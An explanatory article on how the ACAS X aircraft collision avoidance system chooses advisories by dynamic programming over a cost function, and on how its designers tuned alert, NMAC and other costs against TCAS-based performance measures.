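# Designing and Tuning the Cost Function of the ACAS X Collision Avoidance System

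## What ACAS X decides and what its designers must specify

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tracks nearby air traffic and, when a collision threatens, instructs pilots to climb, to descend, or to avoid doing one of these. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on it in 2009, drawing on work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It is intended to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II), which large passenger and cargo aircraft carry worldwide. Both systems give pilots the same kinds of instruction, but they select them differently. TCAS II chooses an instruction using a long list of rules, while ACAS X looks up the expected cost of each possible instruction in a table computed on the ground and issues the one with the lowest expected cost. Designers therefore change how ACAS X behaves mostly by changing the costs and models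 used to compute that table.

### The encounter and the advisories

Airspace design and flight planning keep most aircraft apart, and air traffic controllers handle most of the remaining conflicts. A collision avoidance system acts after these layers, in the final minute before a possible collision (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The aircraft with the system is the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder, which may or may not have its own system. The system is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

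The system issues an advisory (in aviation, a resolution advisory or RA), which sets a range of permitted vertical rates. The advisory is corrective if the aircraft's current rate is outside that range, so the pilot has to manoeuvre into it. It is preventive if the rate is already inside the range and the pilot only has to keep it there. The same advisory can be either, depending on what the aircraft is doing. For example, "do not climb" is preventive for a level aircraft but corrective for a climbing one, which has to level off.

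*Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) lists the eleven actions in the version of ACAS X it describes. The list leaves out a few TCAS II advisories that only limit a climb or descent to a stated rate.

| Action | Permitted vertical rate | Acceleration assumed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict (no advisory) | Any | None |
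| Do not climb; do not descend | Zero or downward; zero or upward | 1/4 g |
| Maintain descent; maintain climb | At least the present rate | 1/4 g |
| Descend; climb (as a first advisory) | At least 1,500 ft/min | 1/4 g |
| Descend; climb (as a later advisory) | At least 1,500 ft/min | 1/3 g |
| Increase descent; increase climb | At least 2,500 ft/min | 1/3 g |

Pilots see only nine of these, because an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min looks the same on the display whether it comes first or later. The model treats the two cases separately because pilots are assumed to respond faster to a follow-up advisory.

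Every advisory has a sense, up or down; "do not climb" counts as down. A reversal changes the advisory to the opposite sense. A strengthening requires a greater vertical rate in the same sense, and a weakening requires a smaller one. A crossing is an advisory that takes the ownship through the intruder's altitude before the two aircraft pass. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that pilots find reversals confusing and are reluctant to fly towards the other aircraft. Even so, a reversal can be safest when the intruder manoeuvres into the path set by the first advisory, and a crossing can be safest when two aircraft are closing so fast vertically that they may swap altitudes before any pilot could respond to an instruction not to.

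The model also restricts which advisory may follow which, with rules similar to those of TCAS II. For example, the 2,500 ft/min advisories can only follow a maintain or a 1,500 ft/min advisory in the same sense.

### TCAS II, the baseline

TCAS II extrapolates the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and estimates the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both fall below set thresholds, it alerts. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the logic selects an advisory. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a pilot delay of 5 seconds and then an acceleration of 0.25 g, and picks the sense that gives the greater separation. It then projects the advisories available in that sense and takes the least demanding one that achieves the required separation. In an example from Katz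 and colleagues, the required separation is 400 ft and the chosen sense is down. The candidates are a climb limited to 500 ft/min, no climb, a descent at 1,500 ft/min and a descent at 2,500 ft/min. The logic issues the 1,500 ft/min descent because it is the least demanding advisory that achieves 400 ft.

The difficulty in TCAS is in the many further rules that cover noisy sensors, slow pilots, several intruders at once, and when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew obeyed a controller and descended as well. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that reversing the second aircraft's advisory from descend to climb would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later wrote a modification for that situation.

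Such modifications came slowly. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009), a Lincoln Laboratory report, lists two problems that the new version was meant to correct, one in the reversal logic and one in an "adjust vertical speed" advisory to which pilots sometimes responded the wrong way. According to Holland and colleagues, Version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it made only a small number of changes. It took so long because the pseudocode, the semi-formal text that specifies the rules, had grown over decades and its parts depended on one another, so a change in one place could upset behaviour elsewhere. *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (Castle, 2012), the FAA's plan for the new system, adds that for each change engineers had to rewrite the text and devise new test cases. Castle, a systems engineer under contract to the FAA,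 told a safety forum in Brussels in June 2014 that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode", according to *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014).

### The decision as a problem of least cost

ACAS X starts from a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical description made up of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a cost for each combination of state and action. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that matters has to be part of the state. Asmar and Kochenderfer use five variables:

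- $h$, the altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship, from −4,000 to 4,000 ft (31 values);
- $\dot{h}_0$, the vertical rate of the ownship, up to 10,000 ft/min either way (25 values);
- $\dot{h}_1$, the vertical rate of the intruder, over the same range (25 values);
- $\tau$, the time to a potential NMAC, from 0 to 40 seconds (41 values);
- $s_{RA}$, the state of the advisory and of the pilot's response to it (19 values).

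The combinations of these discretized variables give about 15 million states. The model omits horizontal position because a vertical advisory does not steer the aircraft sideways. Instead, it summarizes the horizontal geometry in $\tau$, which decreases by one second at each step. This keeps the table small enough to compute, but it treats $\tau$ as known when in flight it is only an estimate.

Katz and colleagues describe an intruder whose vertical acceleration is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. They also describe a pilot whose response delay follows a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting to respond in each second.

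With states, actions, probabilities and costs in place, a computer can work out the best action everywhere by a method called dynamic programming. The core of it is one equation:

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big]$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ is an action, and $s'$ is a possible next state. $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that taking $a$ in $s$ leads to $s'$, and the sum runs over all possible next states. $J_k(s)$ is the lowest expected total cost over the next $k$ steps, starting from $s$. The calculation begins with $J_0(s) = 0$ for every state and works backwards from the moment of potential collision.

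Suppose an NMAC costs 1 and an alert 0.01, the ratio Castle (2014) uses for illustration in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*. The probabilities in this example are invented. In a state one step before the potential collision, the chance of an NMAC is 10% with no advisory, 4% with a climb and 15% with a descent. The expected cost is then 0.10 with no advisory, 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 with a climb, and 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16 with a descent. The climb has the lowest expected cost, so the state gets the value 0.05. One step further back, the calculation counts every path into this state as 0.05 rather than 0.10, because it assumes the system will issue the climb there.

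The optimised logic can account for the benefit of waiting before it issues an advisory. When two aircraft are nearly at the same altitude and either may end up above, a few seconds' delay can avoid an advisory that would later need reversing. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because the old logic had nothing like it. In 2012 the whole computation took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB.

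### How the aircraft uses the table

The table stores the cost of each action in each state, which is the quantity inside the brackets of the equation before the minimum is taken. A real encounter falls between the grid points, so the system estimates its costs by averaging those stored at the surrounding points. Storing only the best action at each point would save space, but there is no way to average "climb" and "descend".

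Every second, the tracking software turns new sensor readings into a set of weighted possible states. The system then looks up the cost of each action in each state, interpolating between grid points, and computes each action's weighted average cost. The action with the lowest average becomes the advisory. In the FAA's illustration, from Castle's 2014 slides, the averages are 0.8 for no alert, 0.1 for level-off, 0.9 for descend and 0.2 for climb, so the system tells the pilot to level off.

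Sensor error enters only through this averaging. The computation on the ground assumes that the aircraft will always know its state exactly. This approximation makes the problem solvable, but the values in the table then omit any benefit of an action that comes from improving the tracking.

### What a designer can change

Rosenkrans, reporting on Castle's talk in Brussels, compares adjusting ACAS X to turning three knobs on a radio. The knobs are the models of motion and response, the offline costs, and the online costs.

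The models supply $T$. They describe how sharply aircraft accelerate and how soon pilots react, so changing them alters the computed risk of each action. Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified case in which every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to respond. The best policy then issues no alert in the last 5 seconds before a collision, because an alert that late could not help. Once the model allows for an immediate response, the region in which the system alerts extends closer to the collision, even though the costs are the same.

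The offline costs make up $C$. They penalize events such as an NMAC, an alert, a reversal or a strengthening, and the recursion propagates each cost back to every earlier state from which the event can follow. Adding an offline cost increases computing time but not the size of the table, as long as the cost depends only on the five state variables.

The states in the table often lack the information a cost depends on. For example, a penalty on changing an advisory within ten seconds of issuing it depends on when the advisory began. Recording that in a state variable with ten values would increase the number of states from 15 million to 150 million. Asmar and Kochenderfer therefore describe online costs, which the aircraft adds in flight to the values it has read from the table. In the FAA's illustration, an online cost of more than 0.1 on the level-off would make climb the lowest-cost action.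 Online costs also handle circumstances outside the model, such as height above the ground. Close to the surface, an infinite cost on descending rules it out. When both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, online costs also help coordinate them. One aircraft tells the other "do not climb" or "do not descend", and the receiving aircraft puts an infinite cost on the actions that conflict with the message.

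An infinite online cost works as a rule, so ACAS X still has some rules. The recursion also leaves out online costs, so the stored values are computed as if all later actions were available, even where an online cost will forbid some of them. The combined system is therefore no longer strictly optimal for the sum of its costs, and the claim to optimality weakens as designers place more of the system's behaviour online.

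An engineer who wants fewer reversals can raise one cost and recompute the table, without tracing how a new clause interacts with hundreds of old ones. The computer adjusts the rest of the policy to the new cost, though engineers still have to run simulations to find the side effects. Manufacturers can load a new table without rewriting code. Before choosing this approach, the FAA compared it with further changes to the TCAS rules, planning along predicted paths, and alerting above a fixed probability of conflict. Castle's 2012 plan listed among the drawbacks that nobody had certified such a system before and that the logic would have no procedural description. With 15 million states, the policy is too large for people to read directly, so engineers have to plot its actions for sample encounters to see what it will do.

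### Optimal for the costs and models supplied

The policy the recursion produces is optimal only in the sense that, on the chosen grid, no other policy has a lower expected cost under the given $T$ and $C$. If either poorly describes what matters, the computer will optimise the wrong thing.

The costs express preferences. No measurement settles how many needless alerts are worth accepting to avoid one NMAC, so the people who set the costs have to judge it and then look at the behaviour that results. Rosenkrans reports that Castle told the Brussels forum a system could be "perfectly safe" in theory if it alerted all the time, long before any danger. A designer who set the cost of alerting to zero would be specifying something close to that system.

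The models can also be wrong about how pilots respond. An earlier version of the logic assumed that every pilot would respond to every alert in the same fixed way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warned that safety can degrade when pilots respond differently in flight, and they proposed a probabilistic model of pilot response instead.

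The early model did not represent approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because they carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. When Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in simulation, ACAS X did better overall but issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS in parallel approaches, an increase of more than a third. From positions and speeds alone, two aircraft lined up for neighbouring runways look much like two aircraft about to collide. The developers therefore built a separate table for these operations, ACAS Xo, which applies only to an aircraft that the crew has selected. The general table still covers all other traffic.

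## Deciding what counts as acceptable behaviour

The designers of ACAS X needed a way to tell whether a given set of costs produced the behaviour they wanted. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe how a team from several organisations reviewed the design requirements of TCAS, the reasons for them, and the lessons from its years in service. Holland and colleagues group the resulting measures under safety, operational suitability and pilot acceptability.

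### Safety

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. In the evaluation by Holland and colleagues, TCAS had a risk ratio of 3.60%, so about 36 NMACs happen with TCAS for every 1,000 that would happen with no system on board.

About 19 of those 36 are unresolved, meaning they would have happened without TCAS and TCAS did not prevent them. About 16 are induced, meaning the aircraft would have passed safely if TCAS had issued no advisory. (The published shares, 1.90% and 1.62%, add up to slightly less than the published total.) Analysts usually look harder at the induced cases, in which a pilot would have been safer without the equipment. The total alone can hide these cases. For example, a new logic that prevents ten more NMACs but causes five others has a better risk ratio, even though someone still has to explain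 the five it caused.

The risk ratio also depends on how the simulated pilots behave. The standard pilot model of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) responds exactly as TCAS assumes, but many real pilots do not. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite a US radar study that estimated that pilots complied with 41% of climb advisories and 59% of descend advisories. Some of the pilots who did not comply had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the separation safe. Even so, Londner and Moss found in their own simulations that standard pilot models may understate collision risk. The risk ratio is therefore more reliable for comparing two systems flown by the same simulated pilots than for predicting how many NMACs will occur in service.

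### Operational suitability

A system can prevent collisions and still interfere with ordinary traffic. The main measure of this interference is the alert rate in encounters that pose no danger. A second measure, the disruptive alert rate, counts only corrective climbs and descents, which require the pilot to leave the present flight path. It excludes preventive advisories, and level-offs are a separate category because pilots who receive one often meant to level off anyway.

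The size of the disruption is the difference between the aircraft's vertical rate and the rate in the advisory. For an aircraft descending at 1,000 ft/min, levelling off is a change of 1,000 ft/min, and climbing at 1,500 ft/min is a change of 2,500 ft/min. Large changes add to pilots' and controllers' workload and can bring the aircraft into conflict with a third aircraft.

Needless alerts can also reduce safety. Castle's 2012 plan notes that nearly all advisories during approaches to parallel runways are corrective, and that a pilot who complies may have to abandon the landing. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, some operators turn off the advisory function of TCAS during such approaches to avoid this. Their aircraft then receive no advisories about any other traffic either.

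### Pilot acceptability

The third group of measures concerns whether pilots will understand and trust the system's advisories. The main ones count reversals and crossings, which can confuse pilots or make them distrust the system. A crossing may also contradict the controller's clearance.

A reversal or a crossing is not always a fault, so the evaluators needed criteria to tell acceptable ones from bad ones. Holland and colleagues accepted a reversal only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created an unsafe vertical chase. Otherwise, the first advisory should have been different. They accepted a crossing only when the two aircraft were closing fast vertically.

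The remaining measures cover the timing of alerts, their duration, and the sequence of advisories within an encounter. Kochenderfer and colleagues give an example in which two aircraft were about to level off 500 ft apart. TCAS issued a crossing descent, reversed it to a climb two seconds later, and changed that to a level-off after another seven seconds. It declared the end of the encounter five seconds after the aircraft had passed each other. The crew would have heard four announcements in 28 seconds, although none were needed.

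Lincoln Laboratory also used a flight deck simulator in which people could fly with different versions of the logic, because counting cannot show whether an alert's timing makes sense to a pilot who is busy flying. Under Castle's plan, once the logic had met its numerical targets, pilots and controllers would judge the most important encounters in focus groups and simulations.

### Where the test encounters came from

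Lincoln Laboratory used four collections of encounters, because no single one could supply all of these measures.

To estimate the risk ratio, the Laboratory built a statistical model of US traffic from nine months of radar data and generated millions of encounters from it, because recorded traffic contains too few NMACs to count. It then simulated TCAS and ACAS X in identical encounters, with the same sensor errors and pilot model, so that any difference in the results came from the logic. A model of the whole airspace is less suitable for measuring alerts in particular procedures. Castle adds that large-scale models do not test low-altitude encounters well, because the system suppresses some advisories near the ground.

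The Laboratory replayed recorded encounters to assess alert rates and acceptability. In 2008 the FAA began the TCAS Operational Performance Assessment (TOPA), a monitoring programme that collects data through a network of radars called the TCAS RA Monitoring System (TRAMS). An aircraft's transponder reports any advisory in force each time one of these radars interrogates it, usually about every 4.6 seconds. Holland and colleagues had more than 100,000 such encounters. They describe the network as covering 21 terminal areas, the busy airspace around major airports, but Londner and Moss list 21 radars, several of which serve the same area, including three in or near New York.

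These encounters come from real traffic, so they are the best evidence of how often a system would bother pilots. However, the transponders report altitude only in steps of 25 or 100 ft. More seriously, the network records an encounter only if TCAS issued an advisory. A replay can therefore show how many of those alerts a new logic would avoid, but not whether it would alert where TCAS does not. The recorded paths may also include the pilot's response to the TCAS advisory, which would not have happened under a different logic.

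European evaluators later dealt with both problems. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) covers ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for aircraft that now carry TCAS. Its set of radar encounters included any close encounter in which TCAS, ACAS Xa or both issued an advisory in simulation. EUROCONTROL also built its own encounter model. Where the radar data showed a TCAS advisory, it removed the advisory's effect from the aircraft's path before using that path.

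It then produced two versions of the model. In the safety version, all aircraft pass within 500 ft of each other horizontally, so only vertical separation can prevent an NMAC. This produces NMACs efficiently, but such encounters are far from typical, so an alert rate computed from them would be a poor estimate of the rate in everyday traffic. The version for measuring operational effects includes aircraft that pass up to 5 nautical miles apart.

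The third US collection consisted of small models of single procedures, such as parallel approaches. Engineers could run a procedure as planned or insert a mistake by a pilot or controller, since waiting for enough real mistakes of this kind would take decades. The results show how the logic handles a given mistake, but the overall risk also depends on how often people make it, and that rate has to come from another source.

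The last collection was for stress testing. Engineers took pairs of flight paths recorded before TCAS came into use and altered them to cover and exceed the range of speeds and geometries in the radar data. These encounters are very unlikely and hard to resolve. They can expose a weakness, but they were not chosen to be representative, so the share that ends in an NMAC does not estimate risk.

### What the monitoring showed

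The monitoring data gave the designers their agenda. More than 80% of the recorded TCAS alerts came during normal, safe operations. Kochenderfer and colleagues give the breakdown for over four years of US data:

| Operation | Share of all TCAS alerts |
|---|---|
| Visual separation of 500 ft vertically | 51% |
| Airport traffic pattern | 15% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 12% |
| Controlled separation of 1,000 ft vertically | 6% |
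| Other | 16% |

The two vertical separations come from the rules of the air. Aircraft under instrument flight rules (IFR) follow a controller's clearance, while pilots under visual flight rules (VFR) mostly avoid other aircraft by looking out for them. IFR aircraft cruise at even thousands of feet on westerly courses and odd thousands on easterly courses, and VFR aircraft cruise 500 ft above those levels. The rules therefore allow an airliner to pass a light aircraft with 500 ft of vertical separation, or another airliner with 1,000 ft.

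Olszta and Olson (2011) examined these cases in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, using 36,689 advisories recorded in 2008 and 2009 around Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and in Southern California. A program sorted the encounters by whether each aircraft was level or levelling off and measured the vertical separation at closest approach.

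| Vertical geometry | About 500 ft apart | About 1,000 ft apart |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft level | 51% | 0% |
| One level, one levelling off | 14% | 5% |
| Both levelling off | 1% | 2% |
| Total, as a share of all advisories | 66% | 7% |

The 66% is higher than the 51% in the earlier table, probably because Olszta and Olson sorted alerts by geometry alone. Jets and light aircraft often fly airport traffic patterns 500 ft apart, so their study would count alerts between them in the 500 ft separation category.

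The 500 ft alerts occur because TCAS requires at least 600 ft of vertical separation, so two level aircraft 500 ft apart will always trigger an alert if they also pass close enough horizontally. The 1,000 ft alerts occur because TCAS has no information that a climbing or descending crew intends to level off. These alerts cluster at particular points on the routes into and out of airports such as Los Angeles and Dallas/Fort Worth, where departing aircraft climb towards arriving ones.

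Most of these alerts required little action from the pilot. When both aircraft were level and 500 ft apart, 90% of the encounters produced only preventive advisories. Across both separations, about 15% of the advisories were corrective climbs or descents. The designers therefore needed the disruptive alert rate as well as the overall rate, because a logic could issue fewer alerts in total but more that require a manoeuvre.

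Whether the alerts were unnecessary is also debatable. ICAO calls an advisory unnecessary if there was no risk of collision, or would have been none, but the system must issue or withhold it before anyone knows this. The original designers of TCAS deliberately chose thresholds that would give a preventive advisory at 500 ft, because a sudden manoeuvre by either aircraft leaves very little time to react. Olson (2013), in *NextGen Collision Avoidance Human Factors Research Program*, describes such an encounter, in which a controller had levelled an airliner 500 ft below a light aircraft and the light aircraft then manoeuvred towards it. The airliner's crew did not respond to the TCAS advisory, and the two aircraft passed 400 ft apart horizontally and 6 ft apart vertically. Olszta and Olson warn that anyone who wants to remove such alerts must examine how this would affect safety.

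The ACAS X team set a separate goal for each of the three procedures that caused the most problems with TCAS. At 500 ft vertical separation, the system should not alert, or should give only preventive advisories. At 1,000 ft vertical separation, it should avoid large changes in vertical rate and prefer a level-off if it has to alert. On parallel approaches, it should alert only if someone makes a dangerous mistake. These priorities reflect American traffic. Visual separation at 500 ft is rare elsewhere, and in Europe the 1,000 ft level-offs are the main source of unwanted advisories.

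### Equal to or better than TCAS

Holland and colleagues state that, to be accepted, ACAS X must perform at least as well as TCAS on all measures. After each full evaluation, the team listed where performance was acceptable and where it was deficient, and ranked the changes it wanted. The engineers who tuned the costs then worked from that list.

According to Castle's plan, safety will largely vary inversely with the number of alerts people consider unnecessary, and all parties have to accept the balance. With an absolute standard, pilots, controllers, airlines and regulators would have had to negotiate that balance. The rule avoided this by using the balance they already lived with under TCAS.

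The main weakness of this approach is that the measures came largely from what people had learned about TCAS and its faults. A new kind of logic may go wrong in a way that TCAS never did and that no measure counts. Holland and colleagues partly made up for this by examining hundreds of individual encounters, especially ones where TCAS and ACAS X behaved very differently. When they found undesirable behaviour, they described it in general terms so that a computer could count it across the whole collection of encounters. This added new measures, but only for faults that appeared in the encounters they examined.

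The designers also did not fully meet the rule. ACAS X ended this stage of tuning with 6% more strengthenings than TCAS, because it starts with the mildest advisory that should be safe and strengthens it only if separation keeps shrinking. TCAS often starts with a disruptive advisory and weakens it later. Fewer disruptive alerts and fewer strengthenings are both reasonable aims, but here they conflict, and a rule that treats every measure alike provides no way to choose between them.

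Europe used criteria drawn up in 2015, with explicit priority levels. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa although it did worse than TCAS on some points. For example, it issued advisories in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The encounters it missed all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harm from the missing advisories.

### Why the measures could not serve as the cost function

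It might seem simplest to give the computer the measures themselves and let it minimise them. The difficulty is that a measure describes a whole collection of encounters, while dynamic programming needs a cost for each single state and action. For $N$ encounters, the alert rate is

$$\text{alert rate} = \frac{\text{number of encounters with at least one alert}}{N}$$

whereas the cost of one encounter is a sum over its seconds, $\sum_t C(s_t, a_t)$. Each term may depend only on the state and action at that moment.

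Some measures translate fairly well into costs. A cost on every change from no advisory to an advisory comes close to counting alerts, although it is applied twice in an encounter with a restart. Similarly, a cost on every NMAC can stand in for the risk ratio. The number of NMACs without the system does not depend on the logic, so reducing NMACs over a given set of encounters reduces the ratio.

The cost function cannot distinguish induced NMACs from unresolved ones. An analyst can identify an induced NMAC only by rerunning the encounter without the system, but the state at the moment of the NMAC contains only the positions, rates and advisory, so both kinds receive the same cost. The state also does not record whether two aircraft are 500 ft apart intentionally. The model treats their future vertical motion as uncertain either way, so any cost that discourages an alert between aircraft that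 are intentionally 500 ft apart also discourages one between aircraft in the same state that are in real danger.

The comparison with TCAS is even harder to express as a cost. The rule limits the total number of reversals over the whole collection to the number TCAS produces, but a cost on reversals applies to each one separately, regardless of how the total compares with that number. Later automated searches combined the measures into a single score, but they used it to compare whole sets of costs after simulation.

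The designers therefore attached costs to events that the table can represent, such as a reversal or a large difference between the current and advised vertical rates. They also gave a small reward for ending an advisory. Each cost affects more than one measure. For instance, raising the cost of a first alert reduces needless alerts but also delays necessary ones, which are then more likely to need strengthening.

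## Pricing the first alert: whether to issue it and which one

The cost of an alert determines how much an advisory must reduce the risk of an NMAC before the system issues it. Other costs influence whether that advisory is mild or demanding. Three Lincoln Laboratory reports, from 2010, 2011 and 2013, each give a set of costs. Over that time the cost of an alert fell from 0.1 to 0.0025, and the number of costs grew from two to seventeen.

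### One NMAC as the unit

An NMAC costs 1 in all three reports. The number is only a convention, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number $m$ changes no decision. The recursion starts from $J_0 = 0$, and at each later step both the immediate cost and the stored future cost carry the factor $m$:

$$\min_a \Big[\, m\,C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, m\,J_{k-1}(s') \Big] = m\,J_k(s)$$

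Multiplying all the costs by a positive number $m$ does not change which action has the lowest cost, so only the ratios between costs matter. If an NMAC has a cost of 1, an alert cost of 0.0025 means 400 alerts count as much as one NMAC.

This gives a simple test for a first alert. Let $c$ be the cost of the alert, $p_0$ the probability of an NMAC if the system stays silent, and $p_1$ the probability if it issues the advisory. The advisory is cheaper when

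$$c + p_1 < p_0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_0 - p_1 > c$$

Other things equal, the 2013 logic issues an alert if doing so cuts the probability of an NMAC by more than 0.25 percentage points. With the alert cost of 0.01 used in the FAA's 2014 illustration, the cut must exceed 1 percentage point. The decision depends on the size of the reduction rather than the level of risk. If an NMAC has a 30% chance with or without the advisory, the 2013 logic does not issue it. If the advisory lowers the chance from 0.4% to 0.1%, the 2013 logic issues it.

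The test includes the cost of the alert even if an NMAC follows. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) contrast this with a cost function by Winder and Kuchar that assigns a collision the same cost whether or not the system alerted. With that function, an alert adds almost no cost when a collision is nearly certain with or without it.

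The NMAC cost also drops abruptly, from 1 when aircraft pass 99 ft apart vertically to 0 when they pass 101 ft apart, so a wider margin does not lower it further. By contrast, the minimum separation that TCAS aims for is always well above 100 ft. When Kochenderfer and colleagues ran an early optimised logic and TCAS through the same encounters in 2010, TCAS produced the greater vertical separation in 16% of them and the optimised logic in 7%. In the rest, the separations were equal, mostly because neither system had alerted.

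None of the three reports derives its alert cost from a valuation of lives or of wasted manoeuvres. The 2010 report describes its value of 0.1 as arbitrary. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) in effect calls its costs "somewhat arbitrary", requiring only that the cost of an alert be small compared with that of an NMAC. Asmar and Kochenderfer tuned the 2013 values over several rounds. Because people may find it hard to think in relative costs, the 2010 report had already suggested working backwards from the required safety. Engineers would compute the logic for many alert costs, plot the resulting rates of NMACs and alerts, and pick the cost that gives the safety they require.

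### The value of waiting

In the test above, $p_0$ is the probability of an NMAC if the system does not alert now but can still alert later, rather than if it never alerts. The recursion gives not alerting now the cost of the best behaviour from the next second on. An alert now therefore has to be better than a later alert as well as better than none.

An example with invented probabilities shows the difference. Two level aircraft approach each other at the same altitude, and if nobody acts, the chance of an NMAC is 10%. A climb now would reduce that chance to 0.6%, with some risk remaining because the intruder may climb too. At an alert cost of 0.0025, the climb has an expected cost of 0.0025 + 0.006 = 0.0085. That is far below the expected cost of doing nothing, 0.10, so a designer who compared only these two options would issue the climb.

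Suppose instead that the system waits five seconds. In 30% of cases the aircraft drift far enough apart to need no advisory. In the other 70% it has become clear which aircraft will be higher, and an advisory in the right sense leaves a risk of 0.2%. The expected cost of waiting is 0.7 × (0.0025 + 0.002) = 0.00315, so the system waits.

This explains the delayed alert near equal altitude that surprised people who had worked on TCAS. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos plotted the best action for two level aircraft against time to closest approach and relative altitude. The alerting region has a notch at its early end, around equal altitude, where the logic does not yet alert.

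A rule that alerts when the probability of conflict passes a fixed threshold does not always choose the best time to alert. Kochenderfer and colleagues construct a case in which a conflict is certain without an alert, an immediate alert leaves some chance of conflict, and an alert one step later leaves none. The threshold rule alerts immediately, whatever the threshold. The dynamic programming solution waits one step, also issues only one alert, and avoids every conflict.

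The advantage was less evident in simulation. The same report also tested three threshold rules. When the aircraft flew most predictably, all three could eliminate conflicts if allowed enough alerts, but the conflict rate of the dynamic programming logic never fell below 0.6%. The report attributes such results mainly to the grid, whose altitude points were 100 ft apart, while the conflict zone extended only 100 ft above and below the aircraft.

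Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos give the expected costs at the moment of the first alert in three sample encounters:

| Encounter | Alert cost | No advisory | Descend | Climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, no turns | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Horizontal motion included | 0.001 | 0.00972 | 0.00928 | 0.0113 |
| Pilot delay uncertain | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.054 |

The logic selected a descend advisory each time, by a small margin. Small margins are normal for a first alert because the system compares the costs every second and usually alerts just after the cost of an advisory drops below the cost of not alerting.

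The alert itself accounts for 0.010 of the expected cost of 0.012 in the head-on encounter. In the encounter that includes horizontal motion, it accounts for only 0.001 of 0.00928, and the rest comes from the remaining risk and from changes the logic might have to make later. The intruder in that encounter steepened its descent, and the logic reversed to a climb three seconds after the first advisory. The aircraft passed 595 ft apart vertically. TCAS alerted 13 seconds earlier in the same encounter, but the vertical separation was only 44 ft.

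### Trading NMACs for alerts

Raising the alert cost can never increase the number of alerts, as long as the aircraft behave as the model assumes. To see why, let $A$ be the expected number of alerts under a given policy and $R$ the expected total of all other costs. Policy 1 is optimal for the alert cost $c_1$, and policy 2 is optimal for a higher alert cost $c_2$. Neither can do better than the other at its own prices:

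$$R_1 + c_1 A_1 \le R_2 + c_1 A_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_2 + c_2 A_2 \le R_1 + c_2 A_1$$

Together these give

$$c_1 (A_1 - A_2) \;\le\; R_2 - R_1 \;\le\; c_2 (A_1 - A_2)$$

Since $c_1$ is smaller than $c_2$, policy 2 cannot alert more often than policy 1. Each alert it avoids adds between $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the other costs.

The 2010 cost function penalized only alerts and NMACs. Kochenderfer and colleagues could therefore state that no policy with the same alert rate has fewer NMACs, and that varying the alert cost traces the best possible tradeoff curve between alert rate and NMAC rate. The claim assumes a sufficiently fine grid. It also weakens once the function includes costs for strengthenings, crossings and other events, because $R$ then combines those costs with the cost of NMACs. A policy can then lower $R$ by crossing less often even as its NMAC rate rises.

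The 2010 report plotted the curve for artificial encounters that began 20 seconds before closest approach. It varied the alert cost from 0 to 1 and simulated 10,000 encounters at each setting. At the high end of this range, the system hardly alerted, and about 80% of encounters passed without a conflict, the same as with no system. At the low end, as many as 99% passed without a conflict, but the system issued many more alerts.

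A second test used 500,000 more realistic encounters from the radar-based model, with the alert cost at 0.1. Per 100,000 encounters, the results were:

| | NMACs | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 311 | 0 |
| TCAS II Version 7.1 | 17 | 51,100 |
| Optimised logic, alert cost 0.1 | 42 | 13,100 |

The optimised logic alerted about a quarter as often as TCAS and allowed about two and a half times as many NMACs. The alert cost was only one reason, because this early logic also could not strengthen or reverse an advisory and did not model sensor error or horizontal motion.

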